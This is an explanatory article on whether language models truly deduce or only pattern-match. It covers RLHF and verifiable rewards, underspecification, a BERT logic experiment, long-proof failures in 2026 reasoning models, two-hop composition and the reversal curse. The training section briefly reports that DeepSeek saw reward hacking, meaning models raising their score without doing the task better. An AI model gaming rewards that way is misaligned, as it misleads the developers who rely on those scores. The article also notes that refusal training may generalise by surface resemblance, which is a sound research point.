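# Pattern matching, logical deduction and unfamiliar prompts in language models

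## The argument and the terms it uses

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It can follow a question with an answer, or the first half of a proof with something that reads like the second half. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Developers make one by adjusting billions of numbers until the program's output fits a very large body of text, without writing the rules of logic into it.

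Language models solve logic puzzles, and in 2026 they produced machine-checked proofs of famous open problems. People disagree about how they do this. One long-standing argument is that a system that learns regularities from text can only match patterns, meaning it answers by using regularities between parts of inputs and parts of outputs. (Researchers have also given "pattern matching" a stricter formal definition.) On this view, such a system cannot really deduce anything, and its answers become unreliable once a prompt differs from the text it learned from. The same worry applies to behavior. If a developer has trained a model to be honest and harmless on one range of prompts, it is not obvious what the model will do on others.

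### How developers build a language model

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most data. The developer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and has the model predict each token from the ones before it. The model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The training program compares those probabilities with the token that actually came next, then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that this token would get a slightly higher probability next time. To write text, the finished model computes the probabilities, picks a token (usually with some randomness), adds it to the text and repeats the process. Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, borrow an example from the computer scientist Murray Shanahan. When a user asks who first walked on the Moon, the model outputs "Neil Armstrong"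 without consulting a database of facts, because those words are the most likely continuation given its training text.

A model at this stage continues any kind of text, so it may well follow a question with five more questions. Developers therefore fine-tune it on prompts paired with the kind of reply they want. The task is still to predict the next token.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model with scores instead of example answers. People compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their picks, and the developer adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 mentions crowd workers who do this kind of selecting. Sometimes the preferences come from a model instead of people. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese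 lab DeepSeek on its model of that name, describes 66,000 pairs of answers judged by an earlier DeepSeek model. Developers use both example answers and preference scores to make models helpful, honest and safe, and training for this purpose is usually called alignment fine-tuning.

For some tasks a program can check the result, because the answer is a number, or code that must pass a test, or a formal proof. The developer can then do without a reward model. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and developers often use it, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes. The version in *DeepSeek-R1* works like this. The model writes 16 answers to one question, and a program gives each a reward *r*. Training then computes how far each answer stands above or below its group:

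*A* = (*r* − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. The mean reward is 0.25, so each right answer has an *A* of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the right answers more probable and the wrong ones less. DeepSeek also gave an equally weighted reward for correct layout, which this example leaves out, but gave none for the reasoning steps that led to the answer. On a 2024 mathematics competition for American school students, accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during this training.

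DeepSeek did not use reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the task any better. For the same reason, when it used preference scores to make a later version more helpful and harmless, it included them only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps.

During the mathematics training the model's responses also grew longer, although nobody had shown it how to write longer ones. The extra text was chain of thought, the intermediate steps that a model writes before its final answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) traces the technique to 2022, when researchers found that models did better on simple logic and mathematics if the prompt included worked examples or just an instruction to think step by step. Reasoning models, which began with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, write a long chain of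 thought by default because developers trained them to, mostly by reinforcement learning.

These steps may not be a record of how the model got its answer. Quanta Magazine describes an experiment in which the lab of Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, replaced a model's correct steps with wrong or irrelevant ones and saw no drop in performance on a formal reasoning task. In another, by researchers at New York University, strings of dots worked in place of readable steps. Although the scientists the magazine interviewed all accepted that such negative findings, especially those from small open models, may not hold for the newest commercial systems, a chain of thought that looks like a deduction is still weak evidence that a deduction took place.

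### Deduction

To deduce is to derive a conclusion that must be true if the premises are true, by rules that hold whatever the premises are about. For example:

> Every nurse on the ward has a key. Dana is a nurse on the ward. So Dana has a key.

> Every zorp on the plim has a dreek. Malk is a zorp on the plim. So Malk has a dreek.

The second argument is as valid as the first, even though "zorp" has no known meaning, because both have the form "every A has a B; x is an A; so x has a B". Validity also doesn't depend on the premises being true. If half the nurses have lost their keys, the premise that every nurse has a key is false, but the conclusion still follows.

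An invalid argument can resemble a deduction. If every nurse on the ward has a key and Dana has a key, someone might conclude that Dana is a nurse on the ward, but Dana could be the caretaker. Philosophers call this kind of guess at an explanation abduction. Floridi and colleagues contrast it with deduction using the example of a wet lawn, where either rain or a sprinkler could explain the wet grass. They distinguish both from induction, which draws a general rule from many observed cases. People rely on abduction and induction for most everyday reasoning, though neither guarantees its conclusion.

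The nonsense version matters because ordinary text contains a lot about nurses and keys and almost nothing about zorps. A system that relies on subject matter could do well on the question about Dana and badly on the one about Malk, while a system that follows the form would handle both the same way.

### In-distribution and out-of-distribution

The training distribution is the range of examples that a model learned from, together with how often each kind occurred. Inputs are in-distribution if they come from the same range with the same frequencies, and out-of-distribution otherwise. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) formally defines out-of-distribution test data as coming from a probability distribution P_OOD that differs from the training distribution P_ID. Test data can therefore differ from training data in range or in frequency. If a model learned addition from two-digit sums,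 a three-digit sum is outside the range. If few of the training sums involved carrying, a test of two-digit sums that almost all involve carrying stays within the range but changes the frequencies. In either case, a feature that predicted the answer in training may become irrelevant or misleading.

The definition can only be applied to a stated set of training data, and for commercial models there isn't one. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) explains that the European Union's AI Act requires providers to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of what they trained on. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text and lists broad types such as software code, prose in many languages and mathematical data. This level of detail is typical, and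 according to the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), no provider named the specific websites it had crawled. The companies' average transparency score in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) fell from 58 to 40 out of 100 in a year, and training data were among the things they disclosed least.

Even if the training data were published, it could still be hard to tell how new a test question is, because a question with new wording may closely resemble something in the data. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for what they call semantic duplicates of test questions. These are training items that look different but pose the same task, or a more general one, so that learning to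 solve the training item is enough to solve the test question. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for 76% of the problems in a harder set from programming contests. The best standard filter removed only 6.5% of the duplicates. The team also added duplicates of half the questions in a reasoning test to the fine-tuning data, at a realistic rate. Accuracy on the *other* half was 10 to 11 points higher than that of models fine-tuned on clean data.

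In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says she does not know how to talk about transfer to new material "when something's been trained on everything". Developers can also deliberately widen the training distribution until it covers most of what users ask, so a model could be very useful even if it generalised poorly. Spiesberger and colleagues raise this as an objection to their own project.

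Researchers who want a clean test therefore often train a small model. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trained one from scratch on simple stories written by GPT-4, which should contain no typos, and then fed it stories with typos. Typos are out-of-distribution for that model, but not for a model trained on internet text, where they are common.

### The argument in four premises

With these terms the argument fits into four premises.

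1. Training rewards fit to the data. It favours whatever brings the output closer to the training text or earns more reward, whichever internal rule produces that output.
2. Many different rules fit the same data equally well.
3. The rule that a model learns need not be the logical one.
4. Rules that agree on the training data can disagree on unfamiliar inputs, and there nothing that the developer checked fixes the output.

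A made-up example illustrates premises 2 and 3. Suppose a model must learn to judge whether a conclusion follows from two premises, and its training data consist of the first four rows below. Under the "form rule", the answer is yes if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are. Under the "fact rule", the answer is yes if the conclusion is true in the real world, regardless of the premises.

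| | Premises | Conclusion | Form rule | Fact rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Every robin is a bird. Every bird is an animal. | Every robin is an animal. | yes | yes |
| Training | Every oak is a tree. Every tree is a plant. | Every oak is a plant. | yes | yes |
| Training | Every robin is a bird. Every bird is an animal. | Every animal is a robin. | no | no |
| Training | Every oak is a tree. Every elm is a tree. | Every oak is an elm. | no | no |
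| New | Every whale is a fish. Every fish has gills. | Every whale has gills. | yes | no |

Both rules score 100% on the training items and would score 100% on a thousand more of the same kind. The usual check, testing on data held back from training, therefore does not distinguish them, and only the whale reveals the difference. Machine-learning researchers call this situation underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports that it is common in modern systems, and that models with equally strong test results can behave very differently in use.

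Alignment fine-tuning is training too, so the premises apply to it. A developer might train a model to refuse dangerous requests, using only examples written in English as chat messages. Those examples fit both "refuse what would cause harm" and "refuse what resembles these messages", but the two rules give different results when the same request arrives in another form.

Premises 1 and 2 are hard to dispute. The main disagreement is over premise 3, which says only that the learned rule *need not* be the logical one. If the training data include the whale, the fact rule no longer fits. Broad data eliminate many bad rules in this way, and the training method may favour some of the remaining rules over others. Only experiments can show, case by case, whether a system learns the wrong rule. Premise 4 is also limited, because an output that nobody has checked may still be correct. The four premises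 support the claim that good results on familiar inputs do not settle how a system will behave on unfamiliar ones, but not the stronger and more popular claim that a system trained on text *cannot* deduce.

### Three positions

The dispute is older than language models. In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that thought is systematic, meaning that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. They argued that neural networks don't guarantee this unless they implement a system of symbols and rules. Thirty years later Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested a related question by training networks to turn simple commands into actions. The networks often failed when a familiar verb appeared in a combination they had not been trained on.

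Floridi and colleagues argue that language models only imitate deduction. In their view, a prompt to think step by step triggers a style of output that accompanies correct solutions in the training text. They compare a model that beats people on a test to a student who has seen a great many worked examples and copes until the format changes. Kambhampati takes a milder view, telling Quanta Magazine that models perform "approximate retrieval" from their training data, which is between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. If this is right, accuracy should fall when a problem has the same logic but is presented in an unfamiliar way.

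Others think that models learn real but partial procedures and apply them unreliably. Psychologists have long distinguished competence from performance, as Mitchell explains in Quanta Magazine. A student can perform well by memorising a solution without understanding it, and a competent student can freeze in an exam. A model's wrong answer might come from lacking a procedure or from failing to apply one, so a single failure does not show that there was no procedure. If this view is right, models should solve some unfamiliar problems but make more errors as the number of steps grows. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI goes further and told Quanta Magazine that "the model is reasoning like a human would".

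The remaining position is that the contrast is badly drawn, because people reason by familiar patterns too. Most readers, for example, probably found Dana easier than Malk. Downes (2026), commenting on the magazine's essay, suspects that the picture of reasoning as a chain of logical steps is "an artifact of centuries of rationalization". In *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answered yes to the question in their title, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* Salvaggio (2026), who rejects that conclusion in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, says they reached it by holding models to the standard that people apply to one another instead of to perfection. Anyone who holds this position should expect people to fail on many of the problems that models fail on.

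Humans and language models may fail on different unfamiliar inputs. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) expect AI to combine superhuman ability in some areas with subhuman ability in others, in patterns unlike those seen in people. If they are right, developers can't reliably predict a model's errors from human ones and still have to test the model on unfamiliar inputs.

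## A model that scored near 100% on logic problems without learning the logic

The robins and the whale were a made-up example of two rules that agree on the training data. Zhang, Li and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, found a real one in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (2022). They trained a small language model on several hundred thousand logic problems. It solved almost all the new problems they gave it until they generated the problems in a different way, even though the logic was the same. The model is long obsolete, but few experiments show so clearly that a model can score high on a test without the ability the test is meant to measure.

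### The problems

The team called its set of problems SimpleLogic. Each problem has facts, rules and a query. A fact is a statement taken as true, such as "Alice is lonely". A rule is an if-then statement with one to three conditions and one conclusion. The query is another statement, and the right answer is True if the facts and rules prove it and False if they don't, so "False" here only means that the statement is unproven.

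A procedure called forward chaining solves every problem of this kind. Suppose the facts are B and C, and the rules are:

- A and B give D
- B gives E
- B and C give F

The procedure starts with a list of known statements, B and C, and checks each rule against it. The rule for D requires A, which is not on the list, so the procedure does not add D. The rule for E requires only B, so it adds E. The rule for F requires B and C, so it adds F. A second pass adds nothing, because D still requires A and no rule leads to A, so the procedure stops. The answer is True for E and F, and False for D.

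A proof's depth is the number of steps it needs. E has depth 1, and a further rule "E and F give G" would put G at depth 2. SimpleLogic problems go up to depth 6 and can have up to 120 rules, most of them irrelevant to the query. The statements are all about someone called Alice and use 150 adjectives whose meanings don't matter. In one problem Alice is lonely, and three of the dozens of rules lead from lonely to tame, from tame to friendly and from friendly to dull. So "Alice is dull" is True, at depth 3.

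### A network with room for the right procedure

The model was BERT, which Google released in 2018. It is a transformer, the type of neural network that today's language models also use, but after fine-tuning it outputs a label, in this case True or False, instead of generating text. It processes a text in one pass through 12 layers. Each layer first moves information between positions in the text, using a mechanism called attention, and then does a small calculation at each position.

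Could such a network do forward chaining at all? Zhang and colleagues proved that it could, by choosing its internal numbers by hand. In their construction the first layer parses the text. It stores each rule as three conditions and a conclusion, and fills any unused condition with a dummy that always counts as true. Every later layer then performs one step. For each condition, attention checks whether the statement is already known, and returns a value between 0.8 and 1 if it is and between 0 and 0.2 if it isn't. The layer adds up the three values of a rule to get *s*, and computes

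10 × [max(0, *s* − 2.3) − max(0, *s* − 2.4)]

If all three conditions are known, *s* is at least 2.4 and the result is 1, which marks the conclusion as known. If any condition is missing, *s* is at most 2.2 and the result is 0. A network with *n* layers can solve any SimpleLogic problem of up to *n* − 2 steps in this way. For BERT the limit is 10 steps, and the problems never need more than 6. The team built the hand-set network, and it got every problem right.

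Because the right parameter settings existed, a failure after ordinary training could not be due to BERT lacking the capacity to solve the problems. The experiment tested whether training would find those settings.

### Same problems, different frequencies

The researchers used two methods to generate training problems. Drawing evenly from all possible problems would not have worked, because over 99.99% of them have the maximum number of statements and rules.

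Rule-Priority draws facts and rules at random, then uses forward chaining to work out what follows from them. It might draw the facts B and C and the three rules above, and compute that E and F are true while A and D are not. Label-Priority first assigns the truth values at random, for example making B, C, E and F true and A and D false. It then picks some of the true ones as facts and adds random rules that are consistent with the assigned values. A rule from B to D would not fit, because it would make D true.

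Both methods can produce any problem in SimpleLogic and differ only in how often they produce each kind. A model that had learned forward chaining would do equally well on tests made by either method. The table gives BERT's accuracy in percent.

| Trained on | Tested on | Depth 0 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-Priority | Rule-Priority | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
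| Rule-Priority | Label-Priority | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Label-Priority | Label-Priority | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Label-Priority | Rule-Priority | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |
| Both | Both | 99.9 | 99.8 | 98.8 | 95.6 |
| Both | Variant of Label-Priority | 98.1 | 92.5 | 65.8 | 55.2 |

The model trained on Rule-Priority problems scored close to 50%, the level of random guessing, on the deepest Label-Priority problems. The model trained on Label-Priority problems scored 53.0% on Rule-Priority problems at depth 2. A model trained on both kinds did well on both, but its accuracy at depth 6 fell to 55.2% when the researchers changed Label-Priority slightly so that true statements tended to have more alternative proofs.

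Enström, Kjellberg and Johansson (2024), in *Reasoning in Transformers*, repeated the experiment and got the same pattern. Their model trained on Rule-Priority problems had 50.0% accuracy on Label-Priority problems of depth 6.

### Why counting the rules works

Zhang and colleagues argue that BERT had learned statistical features, which are properties of a problem that correlate with its answer without being the reason for it. Their main example is the number of rules. The answer is True for 49.9% of Rule-Priority problems with 38 rules and for 92.7% of those with 80 rules. A model that only counted rules could therefore score well above chance.

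The correlation between the number of rules and True answers comes from logic itself, not from a careless dataset. Adding a rule can make more statements provable but can never make a provable statement unprovable, a property called monotonicity. A randomly chosen query is therefore more likely to be True when a problem has more rules. The team found the same tendency in Label-Priority problems and in problems drawn evenly from the whole space. A dataset would lack this correlation only if someone had built it to hide the pattern. The exact shape of the correlation depends on the sampling method, so a model that relies on it becomes less accurate when the method changes.

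To check whether BERT used the rule count, the researchers made a balanced version of Rule-Priority, in which half the problems with each rule count up to 80 had the answer True and half had the answer False. The model trained on the original data scored 88.3% on these problems at depth 6, down from 95.5% on the original ones, although both sets came from the same generator. It must have been relying on the rule count or on something correlated with it. A new model trained on the balanced problems also transferred better, scoring 68.1% on Label-Priority at depth 6, compared with 57.3% for the original model.

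That closes 11 points of a 38-point gap. The researchers attribute the rest to other features, such as the number of facts and the average number of conditions per rule, since a rule with three conditions is harder to satisfy than a rule with one. They did not show that these features account for the remaining gap. BERT may also have learned a few steps of real chaining and guessed beyond that. The nearly perfect transfer from Rule-Priority at depths 0 to 2 would fit this explanation, and the study cannot rule it out.

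Balancing every feature is impractical because it means discarding problems, and the number discarded rises quickly. For the rule count alone, the team had to generate 5.6 million problems to keep 560,000, and it stopped at 80 rules because going to 110 would have taken ten times as many again. Combinations of features are harder to balance because they predict the answer better. Of the Rule-Priority problems with 15 facts, 90.8% are True. That rises to 97.5% if the average rule length also lies in a certain narrow range, and to 99.1% if there are also exactly 58 rules. At 97.5%, one problem in 40 is False. Half of a balanced set has to be False, so the generator must produce 20 problems for each one kept. At 99.1% it must produce about 56. Balancing also works only for features that somebody has thought of.

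Zhang and colleagues concluded that learning to reason from data is difficult in general, and that their result "naturally extends to other neural models". The second claim goes well beyond the experiment, because BERT was small, had to answer in one pass and wrote no intermediate steps.

### Larger models, still in one pass

Size alone does not seem to solve the problem. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (October 2026), Jiang and Zhai gave eight GPT and Qwen models problems of the SimpleLogic type, with invented words for the statements. The models had to answer yes or no without writing out any reasoning. With four rules, GPT-4.1 answered 90.0% of the problems correctly in both of two equivalent wordings. With 32 rules, all eight models scored within four points of chance. The longer problems also needed deeper proofs, so it is unclear whether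 length or depth caused the decline. Unlike Zhang and colleagues' BERT, these models had also not been trained for the task. Still, the 2022 criticism of answers given without written reasoning mostly holds for these newer models.

There is a theoretical reason to expect this. The hand-set BERT needs one layer per step, so it runs out of layers on long proofs. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) proved, assuming a widely believed conjecture about computational complexity, that no transformer with a fixed number of layers can always follow a chain of links to its end in one pass if the chain can be any length. A single layer is enough if the model writes down each link, reads it back and continues from there.

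Here too, being able to represent a procedure did not guarantee learning it. The researchers trained models with reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer. They proved that this training teaches a simplified transformer the step-by-step procedure if the data include enough short chains, but makes almost no progress in any feasible time if all the chains are long. They found a similar pattern when they trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to solve systems of equations where each variable depends on others. Trained only on problems at level 15, the hardest, the model solved 52.9% of new problems at that level. Trained on a mixture of easy and hard problems, it solved 96.2%. Even when the mixture stopped at level 10, it solved 91.6% of the level 15 problems.

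### Writing the deduction out

Writing out reasoning steps can also reduce the failures that shortcuts cause, depending on how the model writes them. Enström and colleagues trained BART, a text-generating model about as small as BERT, on SimpleLogic problems with their proofs. When BART wrote the whole proof and then the answer, the old failure remained. After training on Rule-Priority data, it scored 63.4% on Label-Priority problems at depth 6. In another version, the model only named the next rule to apply. An ordinary program applied the rule, updated the list of facts and returned the problem to the model. This system scored above 99.8% overall on every combination of training and test data.

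A likely explanation is that the number of rules helps predict whether a query is True but not which rule comes next. The remaining mistakes were of a different kind, such as writing "courageous" where the rule had "fearless". The ordinary program did part of the work, so the language model was not quite deducing by itself.

Pan, Ganesh and colleagues (2024), in *Can Transformers Reason Logically?*, came closer to that. They trained transformers to write out the steps of a search procedure for a harder kind of logic problem, deciding whether a set of conditions can all be true together. The models did well on problems from new distributions, the test BERT had failed, as long as the problems were a familiar size. They did much worse on longer problems.

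A model that writes out its steps can still learn shortcuts if it is rewarded for answers it can guess. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) describes training models on questions about what characters in a story believe, using data that allowed shortcuts. The models learned the shortcuts even when reinforcement learning had trained them to write out their thinking before answering, and their written reasoning was worse than that of models without this training.

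One way to avoid this problem is to grade the proof. Opedal, Re and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with A\* Post-Training*, used only provable statements, so there was no True or False to guess, and gave no credit for a proof with a wrong step. Llama models with 1 to 3 billion parameters started at about 0% and reached up to 93.5% after training. This is good evidence that small models can learn to write valid deductions. But the test problems came from the same source as the training problems, so the study does not show whether the skill would carry over to problems from a different generator.

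### Where written deduction breaks down

The main difficulty for large reasoning models is now length. In *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025) noted that DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini scored 96% and 99% on a popular test of finding paths through networks, but that its problems required looking fewer than two steps ahead on average. Accuracy dropped abruptly on deeper problems of the same kind. They also found that most problems in real collections of facts and proofs were shallow enough for the models to handle.

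The recent test most similar to SimpleLogic is a set of 2,400 problems in Prolog, a programming language made of facts and rules. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim, 2026) tested eight reasoning models on these problems, with instructions to think step by step. The models were released between February and April 2026. Only one rule could prove each statement, so the models had no dead ends to explore. All the models were nearly perfect on shallow problems, and most were close to chance beyond depth 10. Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy held up until depth 12 and then fell sharply. GPT-5.5, the best of the eight, still scored 67% at depth 20.

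As problems grew, most of the models increasingly answered "unprovable", although half the queries at every depth were provable. At depth 22, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave this answer for 97 of the 100 provable queries, claiming that facts were missing when they were present. It also gave this answer for 91 of the unprovable queries, which a score based only on final answers would count as correct, but only 11% of those explanations named the fact that was actually missing.

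This looks like BERT's habit of judging a problem by its size, but at least part of it has a more ordinary explanation, the length of the models' output. A typical problem at depth 22 has about 2,400 rules and 6,400 facts, and a proof needs all of them. Four of the models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, wrote fewer than 20,000 tokens on average, or roughly two per rule or fact, which is too few to write out the derivation in full. Two of the smaller Qwen models hit the output limit before giving an answer. Al-Negheimish and colleagues acknowledge that a higher limit might have raised the scores.

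Deeper problems were also longer, so the researchers ran another test on four models using problems of about 2,600 tokens at every depth. The models looked up a stated fact correctly 85.5% of the time, compared with 99.1% in a short problem, so length alone lowered accuracy. Depth lowered it further, to 68.3% at depth 10. For comparison, a Prolog interpreter solves the largest problems in half a second.

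Models also make mistakes in short proofs, so length cannot explain all their errors. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, asked 24 models to write and repair proofs of a few pages at most, and used a program to check every step. On one of the basic proof-writing tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94% and GPT-4.1 scored 35%. On some of the harder tasks, every model failed. The program could ignore slips of notation and find the first real error, which showed that the leading models often had a sound plan for a proof but carried it out badly. Models also used inferences in their own proofs that they rejected as invalid when shown them separately. Unlike BERT, whose failure gave no sign that it had learned the right rule, these models can often recognise the right rule and still break it. This fits the view that they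 have learned real procedures but apply them unreliably.

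## Combining two learned facts

SimpleLogic proofs had up to six steps, but a deduction can go wrong with only two. Suppose a model has learned from one document that Ana's manager is Ruth, and from another that Ruth was born in Leeds. Together, these facts answer the question "Where was Ana's manager born?", but the question does not mention Ruth, who connects them. Researchers call this two-hop reasoning and call Ruth the bridge entity. A model can write "Ana's manager is Ruth" before answering. If it answers "Leeds" straight away, any intermediate step has to happen inside the network.

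A correct answer doesn't prove that the model took both steps. Some document may have contained the sentence "Ana's manager was born in Leeds", or the model may have relied on a resemblance to other examples. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers first need to define exactly what it means to answer by resemblance.

### Pattern matching as swapping fragments

Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, define pattern matching by what the training data support, regardless of the kind of network. In this small made-up example, the first four rows are the training data, and none of them mentions Ruth.

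| | Fragment | Context | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Ana's manager | office floor? | 3 |
| Training | Ben's sister | office floor? | 3 |
| Training | Ana's manager | birthplace? | Leeds |
| Training | Cal's tutor | first language? | Welsh |
| Test | Ben's sister | birthplace? | Leeds, by a swap |
| Test | Cal's tutor | birthplace? | out of reach |

"Ana's manager" and "Ben's sister" have the same output in the one context they share. A learner can therefore treat them as interchangeable, swap one for the other in the third row, and infer that Ben's sister was born in Leeds. The learner can't do this for "Cal's tutor", which shares no context with any other fragment. Swapping the questions doesn't help either, because the only two that share a fragment, floor and birthplace, have different outputs for it.

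The formal definitions generalise this example:

- Two fragments are **functionally equivalent** if the training data contain at least *k* contexts in which both appear, and their outputs agree in every context they share.
- The **substitution graph** has a point for every possible input. A line joins two inputs if swapping equivalent fragments turns one into the other.
- **Coverage** is the set of training inputs plus every input that a path of such lines connects to one of them.

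Pattern matching, in this strict sense, means generalising by such swaps, so it cannot go beyond coverage. The swaps can form chains. For example, if Ben's sister agreed with Dev's neighbour on another question, then Dev's neighbour would be from Leeds too.

A swap requires agreement on *k* questions. In the table *k* is 1, which is risky because Ana's manager and Ben's sister might be two different people who work on the same floor. Agreement on ten questions would make it much less likely that they are different people.

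### How much evidence a network needs

To test the idea, Chang and colleagues filled two lookup tables with random entries from a vocabulary of 50 tokens. The first table, *f*₁, turns two tokens into an intermediate one, as "Ana" and "manager" give "Ruth". The second, *f*₂, combines the intermediate token with a third token to give the answer:

*t* = *f*₂(*f*₁(*x*₁, *x*₂), *x*₃)

The training examples contained the three inputs and the answer but never the intermediate token. The team allowed 70% of each table's entries to appear in training, which left about 61,000 possible combinations. It drew 10,000 of these and trained a 96-million-parameter network on them from scratch, using the design of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019.

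The main test used new combinations of table entries that had each appeared in training. With only 5,000 training examples, all of these combinations were inside coverage at *k* = 1, so a learner that needed only one shared context would have got every one right. The real network needed more shared contexts, and its accuracy rose with *k*. It soon got the well-supported combinations right, but the poorly supported ones lagged even after very long training. All the test items were in-distribution by the usual definition, so that label did not predict which ones the network would get wrong. Chang and colleagues suggest that this dependence on *k* is why language models struggle with rare combinations in ordinary text.

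A sequence of operations may look new but map inputs to outputs in the same way as one from training. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) proposes counting a sequence as out-of-distribution only if its overall mapping from input to output is new.

Outside coverage, accuracy stayed at about 1 in 50, the level of random guessing, no matter how long training ran. The tables were random, so an entry that never appeared in training could have been anything, and a human would have had to guess too. Chang and colleagues used these items as a control. The informative result is how much evidence the network needed inside coverage.

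They also worked out how that need grows. For a vocabulary of *n* tokens, they proved that a learner limited to coverage needs about *n*^*c* training examples to get every new combination right, where

*c* = 2.5 − 0.5/*k*

Ignoring logarithmic factors, the amount of data required grows as a power of the vocabulary size, with an exponent that is 2.25 for *k* = 2 and approaches 2.5 as *k* grows. In experiments, the exponent was 2.13 for a network with 68 million parameters, 2.26 for one with 96 million, and 2.28 for one with 1.5 billion. Mamba, an architecture without attention, also fell within the predicted range. At an exponent of 2.26, doubling the vocabulary multiplies the data requirement by almost five, and making the network bigger did not slow that growth.

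### When one input matters twice

Some tasks make swapping much harder. Suppose the first step finds which city a person is in on a given day, and the second finds that city's weather that day. Ana is in Leeds on Tuesday and Ben is in Leeds on Friday. The fragments "Ana, Tuesday" and "Ben, Friday" both lead to Leeds, but a learner can't swap them because the second step also depends on the day. Learning about "Ana, Tuesday" helps only with other people who are in Leeds on Tuesday.

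Chang and colleagues call this path ambiguity, meaning that one input affects the answer by two routes, here directly and through the city. Their network learned the ordinary two-step task completely from about 20,000 examples, but it still failed on a version with path ambiguity after training on 50,000, most of the possible combinations. The 1.5-billion-parameter network did no better, and Mamba failed in the same way. After 36,000 passes through the data, the original network reached 96% accuracy, but its internal activations showed no common representation of the intermediate token, so in the example it would represent Leeds separately for each day.

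Chang and colleagues also trained networks to output the intermediate token before the answer, a minimal chain of thought. For three-step tasks, the exponent for growth in required data fell from 2.58 to 1.76, and tasks with two, three and five steps now needed about the same growth in data. Writing out the steps turns a long chain into a series of single lookups. Path ambiguity remained a problem. Accuracy improved but was still imperfect under conditions that gave perfect results on the ordinary task, and the internal representation of the intermediate token still varied with the input used twice. The researchers suspect that the same problem contributes to language models' difficulties with planning, but they tested only their synthetic tasks.

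### Two ways past the boundary

These tasks were designed to leave swapping as the main way to generalise. The results therefore show a limit of pattern matching, and they apply to language models only to the extent that those models have no other way to generalise. Chang and colleagues name two other ways.

One way to answer an unfamiliar prompt is to use a general property of an operation. A learner that has learned that addition gives the same result in either order can answer 38 + 57 after seeing only 57 + 38. The random tables had no such properties.

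The other is to reuse one operation in several places. Both steps ordinarily draw on the same facts. "Ruth was born in Leeds" can answer a question about Ruth, or complete the answer to one about Ana's manager if Ruth is that manager. If a network uses the same machinery for both steps, what it learns for one is available for the other. The experiment prevented this reuse by giving each step its own table.

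Arguing that language models cannot deduce requires a different kind of case, in which the training data determine the answer but the model still gets it wrong. Researchers had already found two such cases.

### The reversal curse

If the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne, then Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts like this one, each in 30 different wordings but always in the same order. When the facts put the description first, the model was right 96.7% of the time on questions that gave the description and asked for the name, but only 0.1% of the time on the reverse. When the facts put the name first, it was right 50.0% of the time in the same order and 0.0% in reverse, where it gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one. Adding other facts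 in both orders, to show the model that facts can be reversed, didn't help.

"The Reversal Curse" reports a similar asymmetry with facts about real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but not Tom Cruise as her son. This second test is weaker evidence, since nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order occurred in the training data, and OpenAI may have trained the model not to discuss private individuals.

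The reversal curse disappears when the fact is in the prompt. When GPT-4 was given "A is B", it inferred "B is A" without trouble. So the failure lies in what training stores, and it doesn't show that the model is unable to draw the inference. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) gives the simplest explanation. When a model learns to predict text from left to right, the sentence "A is B" trains it to produce B after A, but not A after B.

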